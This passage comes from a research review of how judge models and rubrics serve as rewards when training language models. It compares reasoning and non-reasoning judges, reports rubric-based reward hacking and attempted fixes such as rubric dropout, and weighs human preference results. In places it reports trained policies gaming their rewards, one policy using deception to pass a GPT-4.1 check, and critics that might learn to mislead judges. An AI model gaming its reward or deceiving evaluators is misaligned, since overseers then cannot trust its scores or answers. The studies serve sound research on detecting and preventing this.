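In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning. They studied creative writing, using as their gold judge a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories Reddit users had voted higher. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its verdicts, then trained policies on those judges' choices between pairs of new stories.

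The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the non-reasoning judges did at every size. But policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight comparisons. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the non-reasoning judge's policy | 95% interval |
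|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The intervals cover uncertainty in the ratings but not the chance that a repeated training run would turn out differently.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, because in a trial this gave much higher accuracy than imitating reasoning written by Qwen3-32B (83.2% against 64.7%). Liu and colleagues' judges also failed when trained that way. In both studies, the winning judges were the ones that worked most like the gold judge. Liu and colleagues' winning judges copied their gold judge's reasoning, while Raychev and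 colleagues' gave verdicts without reasoning, as their gold judge did. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that their non-reasoning judges may have benefited from sharing preferences with a non-reasoning gold judge. If so, neither study shows which format leads to better writing.

Their one check with another judge was inconclusive. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters compared the best stories from two pairs of policies and chose the non-reasoning judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, or about half. The winning policies also seemed to have learned a formula. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the non-reasoning judge's policy began with the same line.

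Larger judges helped in this study too, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the non-reasoning judge from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. Size helped less consistently with reasoning judges, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

Accuracy on fixed pairs was again a poor predictor of training results. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version as a reward. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3% accuracy. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains by the end, 130 points on average compared with 60. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked after about 130 steps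 and the next largest after about 320. The two smallest were still near their best when the run ended after about 460 steps.

### Rewards built from rubrics

Many developers now give the judge a checklist, or rubric, written for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share it marks as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways this method can fail, using medical and science questions. The judge may apply the rubric incorrectly, or the rubric may leave out something important.

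To study the first problem, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with two judges. GPT-4o-mini is cheap and fairly inaccurate, and gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 re-marked the answers. The panel members are also models, but their agreement with expert graders on individual criteria was within the range of agreement between the experts.

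The researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the previous checkpoint were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The most common error, about a third of the total, was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion, for example one that named a drug but not its dose when the criterion required both. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, made about a seventh as many errors, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

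HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, supports this result. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

The second problem remained even with the stronger judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

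The rubrics may explain why. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on checking that a statement was true or that something undesirable was absent. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding material, and the answers did grow longer and contain more false claims. This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would help. Models rather than people compared the whole answers, so the models' strong preference for brevity may exaggerate the harm.

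Training may not require a larger judge once a judge can apply a rubric reliably. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a judge with 32 billion parameters was about as useful for training as one with 235 billion or a leading proprietary model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated the resulting policies, so this comparison also depends on a model's scores.

### Attempts at repair

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the reward a less stable target by removing a random part of each rubric at each training step. Their method scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so comparisons between them stay fair. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, was the gold judge.

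Without the method, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Using the method to remove about half the criteria at each step reduced that fall to 16.4 points but barely changed the peak.

The researchers argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge couldn't make its score fall while the other judge's score rises. That makes the decline convincing. The benefit of dropout is less certain because the evidence for it is a higher gold score, which could partly reflect a change in the gold judge's errors.

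Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raises that to 50%. Yang and colleagues also tried this, and it improved the gold score further.

Another option is to stop training in time, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for this that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is hidden. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write that way unprompted. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until at or near the end. But the difference would also be small if the policy had learned to satisfy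 a bad rubric, so the signal can't be used to detect one.

*RubricArmor* (2026) addresses faulty rubrics before training begins by simulating how a policy might exploit a rubric, then revising the rubric to catch the defects this exposes. Methods that update rubrics during training can respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) takes that second route and trains the judge alongside the policy. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, its policy scored 9.2 points higher on Arena-Hard than one trained with fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. The method also did better under DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the main evaluator. Liu and colleagues' policy used deception to pass the same GPT-4.1 check on Arena-Hard, though nothing suggests that the DynamicRubric policy was deceptive.

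The debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues are firmer evidence of a fix, because they measured accuracy against correct answers. A trained critic kept a weaker judge reliable for much longer. Essays and advice can't be checked this way, so a critic might learn to mislead the judge there as well.

### What people preferred

None of these studies had people compare policies trained with reasoning judges to policies trained with non-reasoning judges. People have compared some policies trained with other model-based rewards to the original models, and mostly preferred the trained policies.

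In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trained policy won 72 of 100 blind human comparisons on science questions and the original model won six, with the rest tied or unclear. The human labels and GPT-4o's rubric scores agreed in 69 of the 72 cases where each favoured one of the answers. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%. A majority of four model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3%. The annotators were not experts, and the test was small.

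These results are compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that model judges preferred the original model when they had no rubric. The original model in the science comparison was a base model without instruction training, which is easier to improve on than the instruction-tuned model that Mahmoud and colleagues started from. The annotators could also see the rubric's headings, which may have drawn their attention to the qualities that training had rewarded.

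Expert ratings also show that reward design can matter a good deal. *RAR^2* (2026) compares two 4-billion-parameter policies, one trained with ordinary rubric rewards and the other with rewards designed to account for how reliable the rubric judgments are. Experts who didn't know which policy had written which answer preferred the second policy on 72 of 100 medical questions and the first on nine. On 100 questions from PRBench, a benchmark of professional reasoning, they preferred the second on 79 and the first on 18. Even a recent judge, GPT-6 Astra, gave identical totals for only 76 of the same 100 PRBench answers when it marked them four times.
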